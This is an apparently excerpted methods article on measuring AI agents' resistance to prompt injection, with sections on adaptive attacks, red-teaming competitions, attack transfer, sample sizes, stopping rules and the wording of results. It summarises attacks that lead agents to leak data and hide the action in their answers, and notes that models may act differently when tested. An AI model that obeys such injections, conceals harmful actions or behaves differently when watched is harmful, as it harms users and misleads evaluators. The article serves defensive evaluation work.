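| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The fixed injection failed in all 50 cases against Gemini 3.5 Flash, which puts an upper bound of 5.8% on that injection's success rate. The attacker that learned from failures succeeded in 14 of the same 50 cases, compared with 4 for the attacker that didn't. The size of the difference is uncertain with 50 cases, but the learning attacker did better on all three models.

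### When an adaptive attack finds nothing

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is broken or weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, searched for adaptive attacks with a published program that improves injections by comparing the scores of its earlier attempts. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the program had no differences in score to learn from. The paper notes that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

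In the *AutoDojo* (2026) benchmark, the search for new injections sometimes scored lower than a fixed attack it had started from, partly because it had to return newly written text even if the original worked better. A real attacker would use the original, so testers should report the best result from any attack they tried, fixed or adaptive. They can also run the search on a system known to be vulnerable, as a positive control to check that the search can find attacks that work.

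Testing only one defence against an adaptive attacker can easily distort a comparison. *RATION* (2026) allowed up to 200 agent runs per task for attacks on its own access-control system, but did not optimise attacks against the competing defences. This favours the competitors, which, as the researchers point out, may be more vulnerable than their results suggest.

The choice of cases can also distort a comparison. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. But it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. Some of the difference therefore comes from testing the adaptive attacks on cases that were harder to defend.

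### Two public competitions

Public competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules. Even so, participants repeatedly succeeded against every model on every behaviour they targeted. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

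The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed on nearly all of them. Every attack in the benchmark had already worked against some model, so these rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of attacks known to work. The attacks also worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two models that had not been in the competition.

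*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, the one that CAISI helped analyse. The competition excluded attacks typed into the chat. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed the harmful action in its final answer. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

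Participants could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked providers to turn off extra protections such as filters. Real attackers would usually have a harder job, although they would have more time than the three weeks participants had.

One new idea can affect many cells. One participant's template in this competition, which presents the agent's task as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. A seventh variant of this kind could produce harm on several of the invented models even if the other six kept failing.

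### What transfer implies for a clean column

How much a clean column in the matrix shows depends partly on how well attacks transfer from one model to another. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten the far more vulnerable Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

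In the invented matrix, variant 3 harmed models A and B but not C or D. If A and B are weak models, the team should expect this result even if C and D have serious weaknesses of their own. A column with no successful attacks is stronger evidence of resistance if the variants include attacks that have beaten a strong model. Suppose model D faced six such attacks, each with a 44% chance of success. If their outcomes were unrelated and each attack were tried once, all six would fail about 3% of the time.

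Zou and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If model B is an earlier version of model D, an attack that worked on B is worth running more times on D, even though its cell for D shows no successes.

An attacker can also practise on one model before attacking another. Xiong and colleagues used a technique that their system had learned from failed attacks on Opus 4.6 against Gemini 3.5 Flash, without any further learning. The number of successful cases rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a company cannot rely on limiting outsiders' queries to protect its agent.

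### Whether differences between models are real

A low success rate after many attempts by motivated attackers is still evidence of relative resistance. In the 2026 competition, about 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, although participants were competing for prize money. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, about 1,000 would have succeeded. In 24 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5.

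Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences mostly reflect the models. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable during the competition. Participants saw anonymous model names in an order that varied from person to person, so they could not avoid a model with a strong reputation. Opus 4.5 also had the lowest attack success rate when every model faced the same collection of successful attacks, but that comparison favours strong models because most of the collection came from attacks on weaker ones. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence because it set the same limit of 64 attempts per task for every model, and the models still differed widely.

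Attackers in the competition made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. Dividing successes by attempts corrects for this difference, but not for what attackers might have learned from additional attempts. If Opus 4.5 had received another 7,600 attempts, about 21% of them would have had to succeed for its overall rate to match Gemini's. Its observed rate was 0.5%, so the unequal number of attempts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It could more easily change the order of models with similar rates.

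Successes can jump suddenly, though. For several models, they rose more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective strategy and kept using it. Participants who give up on a difficult model early may never find the strategy that works on it.

Unequal effort can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, when participants already had working attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the 2026 results, so the thousands of attempts are not independent tests of a model's security.

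Every cell in the invented matrix has five runs, but the team may still have put more effort into attacking some models than others. If it wrote its variants while trying them out on model A, the attacks were adapted to A rather than D, which could explain some of the difference between 3/30 and 0/30.

### Evidence of genuine resistance

If model D is resistant, attacks that nobody used while building or tuning the system should fail about as often as familiar ones. The new attacks should be of different kinds, for example in how they try to persuade the agent and where they appear. If only the new attacks succeed, that would suggest the system had learned to reject particular texts.

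The evidence is much stronger if an adaptive attacker has also tried and failed. The tester then has to state the attacker's budget, including how many attempts it had per task, what feedback it got after each failure, and which model or people wrote the attacks. A 0% success rate after 64 attempts per task is informative if the same attacker broke Kimi K2 on 95% of tasks, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts or a better method might still succeed.

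The result should also persist in other harnesses. The two models that withstood Saban's handwritten injections in a browser often followed them in a coding harness. A harness also determines how a web page is formatted for the model. Chen and colleagues asked models to identify injections in raw HTML and in Markdown, a simpler text format, and checked that the full injection was present in both. For three types of attack, detection rates were 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown. Models may also act differently when they recognize that they are being tested, so even results that are consistent across harnesses may not carry over to real use.

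Finally, the traces should show that the attacks failed because the agent recognised them or because an enforced permission blocked the action. The agent has to recognise the attack during the task. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages in two tests, first to classify and then to use in a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Model D would not meet this condition, because it tried to carry out the attack in nine of its 17 exposed runs.

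An enforced permission can support a claim about untried attacks, because the wording of an injection does not change what the agent is allowed to do. The claim covers only attacks whose goal requires the forbidden action. For example, a company could block model D from sending files to outside addresses, but an injection could still make it give its own user a false answer.

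## Planning the next test and wording its result

Suppose the team behind the invented matrix can do another 120 runs. The decisions it makes before starting them will largely determine what it can claim afterwards.

### Decisions before the first run

The team should begin by writing down the claim it hopes to make. The claim should name the system, the attacks and the harm, because the team can't plan its runs from a claim as vague as "Model D is secure". For example, the claim could be that model D, in its current harness, rarely sends the customer list to an outsider after reading an injection from a particular attack generator.

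"Rarely" then needs a number, the highest failure rate the company will tolerate. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to CAISI, recommends setting such thresholds by what the agent is used for, with a stricter one for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. It expects that unattended agents in areas such as critical infrastructure will be required to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. Establishing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and establishing one below 0.001% takes almost 300,000. The invented team settles for 5%, which takes 59 clean runs.

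The next step is to decide what counts as one trial, which is a single run when the attacks are fixed and a whole campaign when the attacker adapts. Kaur warns that testers are most likely to misuse her formulas in their own favour by counting each try within a campaign as a separate trial. To repeat a campaign independently, testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the earlier campaign.

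The positive controls should come before the runs that count, because a fault discovered later could invalidate all of them.

The team can then set the number of runs. Its claim covers only runs in which model D reads the attack, which happened in 17 of the 30 earlier runs. At that rate, the team would have to start about 104 runs to get 59 that count. Even then, a good agent could easily fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of 59 clean runs. A plan that requires 93 runs that count and allows one harmful run gives the same 5% bound, and the same agent would pass it 76% of the time. At the earlier rate, the team would have to start about 164 runs, which is more than it can run. It should therefore fix the crashes and choose tasks that require the agent to open the poisoned document.

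The team also has to set a stopping rule, which determines when the test ends. The simplest is to stop after the planned number of runs, whatever the results.

Finally, the team has to decide what counts as harm before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to reclassify an awkward run as harmless. It also needs to check the scorer separately for each kind of attack. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) compared several automatic judges on 22 categories of attack. On attacks that use terminal control codes, a static detector was right 89.3% of the time and GPT-4o 64.3%. Scoring uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack and much less on the model under attack, so a scorer that works for the six old variants may fail on a new kind.

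The definition should also grade harm by severity, since a deleted database matters more than a greeting sent to the wrong person. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. For a small team, a dated file that nobody edits afterwards would be enough.

### Four ways to spend 120 runs

The table shows what four designs would establish if every run were valid and clean. The bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

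| Design | Upper bound | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 variants on 4 models, 5 runs per cell | 45% for each cell | Which combinations fail often? |
| 30 variants on 4 models, 1 run per cell | 9.5% for each model's average | How do four models fare against this kind of attack? |
| 60 variants on 2 models, 1 run per cell | 4.9% for each model's average | Is either of two candidates good enough? |
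| 1 variant on 1 model, 120 runs | 2.5% for the cell | Does a known attack still work after a fix? |

The last design has the lowest bound, but only for one text. The original design also bounds each model's average at 9.5%, but only across its own six variants. If a test instead uses 30 variants drawn at random from one family of attacks, the 9.5% bound applies to the whole family.

When a claim is about a family of attacks, testing more variants usually helps more than repeating the same ones. Suppose that one variant in ten always works on model D and the others never do. If the team tested six randomly chosen variants, there would be a 53% chance that all six failed, however often the team ran each one. With thirty variants, the chance that all of them failed would be only 4%.

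Evaluations of other abilities show the same advantage. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding questions and then adding new wordings of the prompt.

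New variants aren't free, however, because somebody has to write and check them. For coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates that the most precise number of runs per problem is about

0.53 × √(cost of a new problem / cost of a run)

Repetition therefore becomes worthwhile when a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of one run, and five runs per problem are best when it takes about 88 times. If the same formula held for attacks, two or three runs would be best for a variant that took 20 times the resources of one run. The factor 0.53 comes from one coding benchmark, so a security team would have to estimate its own. A rough guess is good enough, since using five runs per problem widens the interval by only 9% when a new problem takes a tenth of the resources assumed.

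With only one run per variant, the team can't tell whether a variant works always or occasionally, which determines what an attacker gains from trying again. The team also can't estimate the correlation between runs of the same variant. To estimate it, the team could run a few variants twice.

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combined repeats and variants to study how rewriting a codebase affects coding agents. For each task, the agent ran 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions that behaved identically. The repeats showed how much the results varied by chance, so the researchers could separate chance from the effect of the rewriting. The invented team could do the same with variant 3, running the original text 20 times and each of 20 paraphrases once. If the paraphrases fail much more often than the original, the attack depends on its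 exact wording.

### Screening first, then confirming

The team can split its budget between two designs, first screening many variants once each and then concentrating on the cells that look dangerous.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, measured how much it can help to concentrate test runs on selected scenarios. They used 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, with no attacker. They weighted each failure from 1, for a task that only looked something up, to 5, for one that involved an irreversible action. Their method chose each next scenario by its weight, its features and the failures seen so far. With 50 runs, it found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect chooser could have found, compared with 25% when the runs were spread evenly. Much of the gain doesn't require elaborate statistics, since a simple rule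 that usually picked the scenario with the highest product of weight and observed failure rate found 82%.

Those scenarios failed often, so the method had many failures to learn from. In a matrix with few failures, attempts and near failures are more useful signals, such as a run in which the agent opened the right settings page but mistyped the address.

Suppose the team runs 60 new variants once each on model D. No run does harm, but the agent attempts the attack in five. In the second stage, the team reruns each of those five variants eight times and reruns 20 variants, chosen at random from the other 55, once each. The random sample matters because some dangerous variants will have shown no sign of danger in a single run. Jain and colleagues could have estimated how common such misses were in their matrix if they had chosen at random which scenarios to repeat.

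If 10 of the 40 runs on the suspicious variants do harm and none of the other 20 do, the raw rate is 10 of 60 runs, or 17%. This greatly overstates the average across variants, because the team ran most of the tests on the variants it suspected. Weighting each group by its share of the 60 variants gives 5/60 × 25% + 55/60 × 0%, or about 2%. The 20 harmless runs are still consistent with an average rate of up to 14% among the variants that had looked harmless.

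### Keeping the two stages apart

The team should judge the selected variants only by the fresh runs, because luck probably contributed to the bad or clean results that led the team to pick them.

Suppose all 24 cells of a matrix have a failure rate of 27%. About five of them will have no failures in five runs. If the team then runs each of those cells five more times, each has a 21% chance of again having no failures. If the team adds both stages together, it reports such a cell as 0/10 with an upper bound of 26%, which is below the true rate. A method that should be wrong at most one time in twenty is then wrong for about one in five of the cells the team followed up. The five new runs alone give a correct upper bound of 45%.

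Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this problem, which they call the winner's curse, in developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score on the same questions. Their remedy is to freeze a shortlist of prompts after the search, then use some new questions to choose between them and other new questions to measure how well the chosen prompt performs. A team needs the same separation when it tunes a defence against its attack variants or an attack against its model.

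The first-stage screen was designed to estimate the average over that family of variants. Its 0/60 result still supports an upper bound of 4.9% on that average, because the team planned all 60 runs in advance and counted all of them.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

The ordinary upper bound assumes that the number of runs did not depend on the results. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is exactly 10%, and the team wants to show that it is lower. If the team plans 29 runs and requires all of them to be clean, it will wrongly succeed about 5% of the time. If it instead recalculates the bound after every run and stops as soon as the bound drops below 10%, it can succeed with no harmful runs in 29, one in 46, two in 61 and so on. Within 120 runs, it will wrongly succeed about 13% of the time, because each check is another chance to get a lucky result. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues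 (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary *p*-value will eventually get a significant result even when there is nothing to find.

A team can check results continuously if the test is designed for it. One way is to keep a running score, called an e-process, of the evidence against the claim the team wants to disprove, here that model D fails in at least 5% of runs. The team picks a lower rate it considers plausible, say 1%, and starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each clean run and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each harmful run.

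If the true rate is 5% or more, the bets do not raise the score on average, and the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every run and stop when it reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies the same idea to evaluations with few labelled answers, gives the general threshold as 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a false conclusion.

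| Harmful runs | Total runs needed with the running score | Total runs needed with a size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 59 |
| 1 | 113 | 93 |
| 2 | 153 | 124 |

The running score needs more runs, but the team doesn't have to decide in advance how many harmful runs to allow and can continue after one occurs. For the calculation to apply to a family of attacks, the team has to draw a new variant at random for each run and start each run from a clean environment.

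The team can keep a second score for the opposite conclusion, that the failure rate is too high. If the team bets on a rate of 20% against one of at most 5%, each harmful run multiplies this score by 4 and each clean run by 0.84. Three harmful runs among the first nine would be enough to stop and report that the rate is too high. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar two-sided rule for false statements in single answers. Sampling stops once an interval designed for repeated checking lies entirely above or below the tolerated rate.

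Zhou and colleagues let the tester use earlier failures to choose where to look next. Their test can then show that the system fails too often on some sizeable group of inputs. In simulations where the tester knew where the weakness was, 15 to 25 observations were enough to show this. They also prove that until an adaptive search has used up its budget, no valid test can usefully certify that the search will fail, because the next attempt might succeed. Systems with a serious weakness also passed when the search was weak, and Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting such a pass as robustness.

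*Knowing When to Stop* describes a different method, developed at AISI, that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough. In nine test settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials. But a run of zeros quickly narrows the interval, even if rare successes just haven't appeared yet, so the software treats the interval as five times its actual width when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so the savings may be much smaller in a security test in which most attacks fail. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The method can save computation, but a team that needs a guaranteed error rate should use a fixed sample size or a running score.

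### What a report of zero failures should contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which testers complete once for each model and each category of harm. They describe the threat, the attack procedure and the trial unit, then give the exact numbers of trials and harmful outcomes and how strongly the trials were correlated. They also report two upper bounds, one exact and one adjusted for that correlation. Other fields cover the smallest difference the test could detect, how often the procedure succeeds against vulnerable and resistant models, and how the model did against reworded and unfamiliar attacks. Testers must also state the strongest claim the design supports.

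Kaur compared this with nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in the nine documents gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described the correlation between trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary. Its newest document dates from May 2025, so the review does not show what laboratories publish now. Reflection's 2026 report on Beam, for example, gives the number of runs for some of its tests.

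A large laboratory already has the information needed for most of the fields, but a small team will struggle with some of them, especially the success rate against a model known to be resistant. The shorter version below keeps what readers need to recalculate the bound and see what the zeros include.

| Field | Entry for model D (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Model D, with the version of the model and harness and the date |
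| Attacks | Six fixed variants, not adapted to model D |
| Harm and scorer | The customer list leaves the sandbox; a program checks the outgoing data |
| Trial unit and stopping rule | One run; five runs per variant, fixed in advance |
| Runs | 30 started, 25 valid, 17 exposed to the attack |
| Harmful runs and attempts | 0 harmful; 9 attempts among the exposed runs |
| Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) | 11% of valid runs; 16% of exposed runs |
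| Correlation between runs | Not measured; the bounds apply to these six variants only |
| Controls | Variants 3 and 5 harmed another model; the other four have harmed none |

The team should report the counts for each variant, since 25 valid runs could include five of one variant and only two of another. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst case and the spread alongside the average. For the whole matrix, the worst case is variant 3 on model A, with harm in two of five runs. Reporting only the 3.3% average would hide that result.

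### Three claims rewritten

The left column lists claims that someone might make after a quick look at the invented matrix, and the right column lists what the data support.

| Overclaim | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| "Model A is immune to variant 1." | "Variant 1 caused no recorded harm in five runs on model A. If all five runs were valid, its success rate in this set-up is below 45%, with 95% confidence. Variant 1 has not harmed any model so far, so it may not work at all." |
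| "Model D resists prompt injection." | "Model D did no harm in 25 valid runs with six attack variants. Its average failure rate against these variants is below 11%, with 95% confidence. It read the attack in 17 runs and tried to carry it out in nine, so its safety in this test depended partly on failed execution." |
| "Our agents stop 97% of attacks." | "We recorded harm in 4 of 120 runs, all with variants 3 and 5 on models A and B. Five runs on model D crashed before the agent acted, and we have not checked the logs of the other models. These results do not rank the four models or cover other kinds of attack." |

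The 97% is the share of runs without recorded harm, but "stop" implies that the agents did something to prevent harm. The figure also doesn't show variant 3's 15% success rate.

The supported wordings may be too long for a headline or summary that has room for only one sentence. That sentence should give the counts and leave out the interpretation, as in "No harm in 25 valid runs with six fixed attacks." Readers can work out the bound from the counts.

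### Why small tests are still worth running

Five runs per cell are worth paying for because they find common failures at low cost, although bounds as high as 45% make them a poor way to prove safety. They have a 97% chance of revealing an attack that works half the time, and a 67% chance of revealing one that works 20% of the time. In the invented matrix, 120 runs revealed two working attacks, which the developers can study and defend against. One reproducible failure is enough reason to delay a release, however few runs it took to find.

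Small tests also expose broken set-ups before anyone runs a large one. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiment, a single logged run would have revealed that the server was rejecting every request. The invented team read traces from 30 runs and found that model D had finished eight of them without opening the poisoned document. At that rate, about 800 of 3,000 runs would have shown nothing about how the model responds to the attack.

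Ruling out high failure rates is useful too, because real attacks often succeed at high rates. The attacks that red teamers wrote for Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 81% of the time. An agent that vulnerable would have less than one chance in a thousand of resisting the attack in all five of five independent runs, so five runs without a failure against those attacks would be good evidence that a new model or defence had made a difference.

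For rare harm, the objection is right. The last field of Kaur's template is for such cases. Testers use it to state that no test they could feasibly run would settle the question, and to name the other evidence they rely on. For model D, that evidence could be a permission setting that stops it from sending files outside the company.
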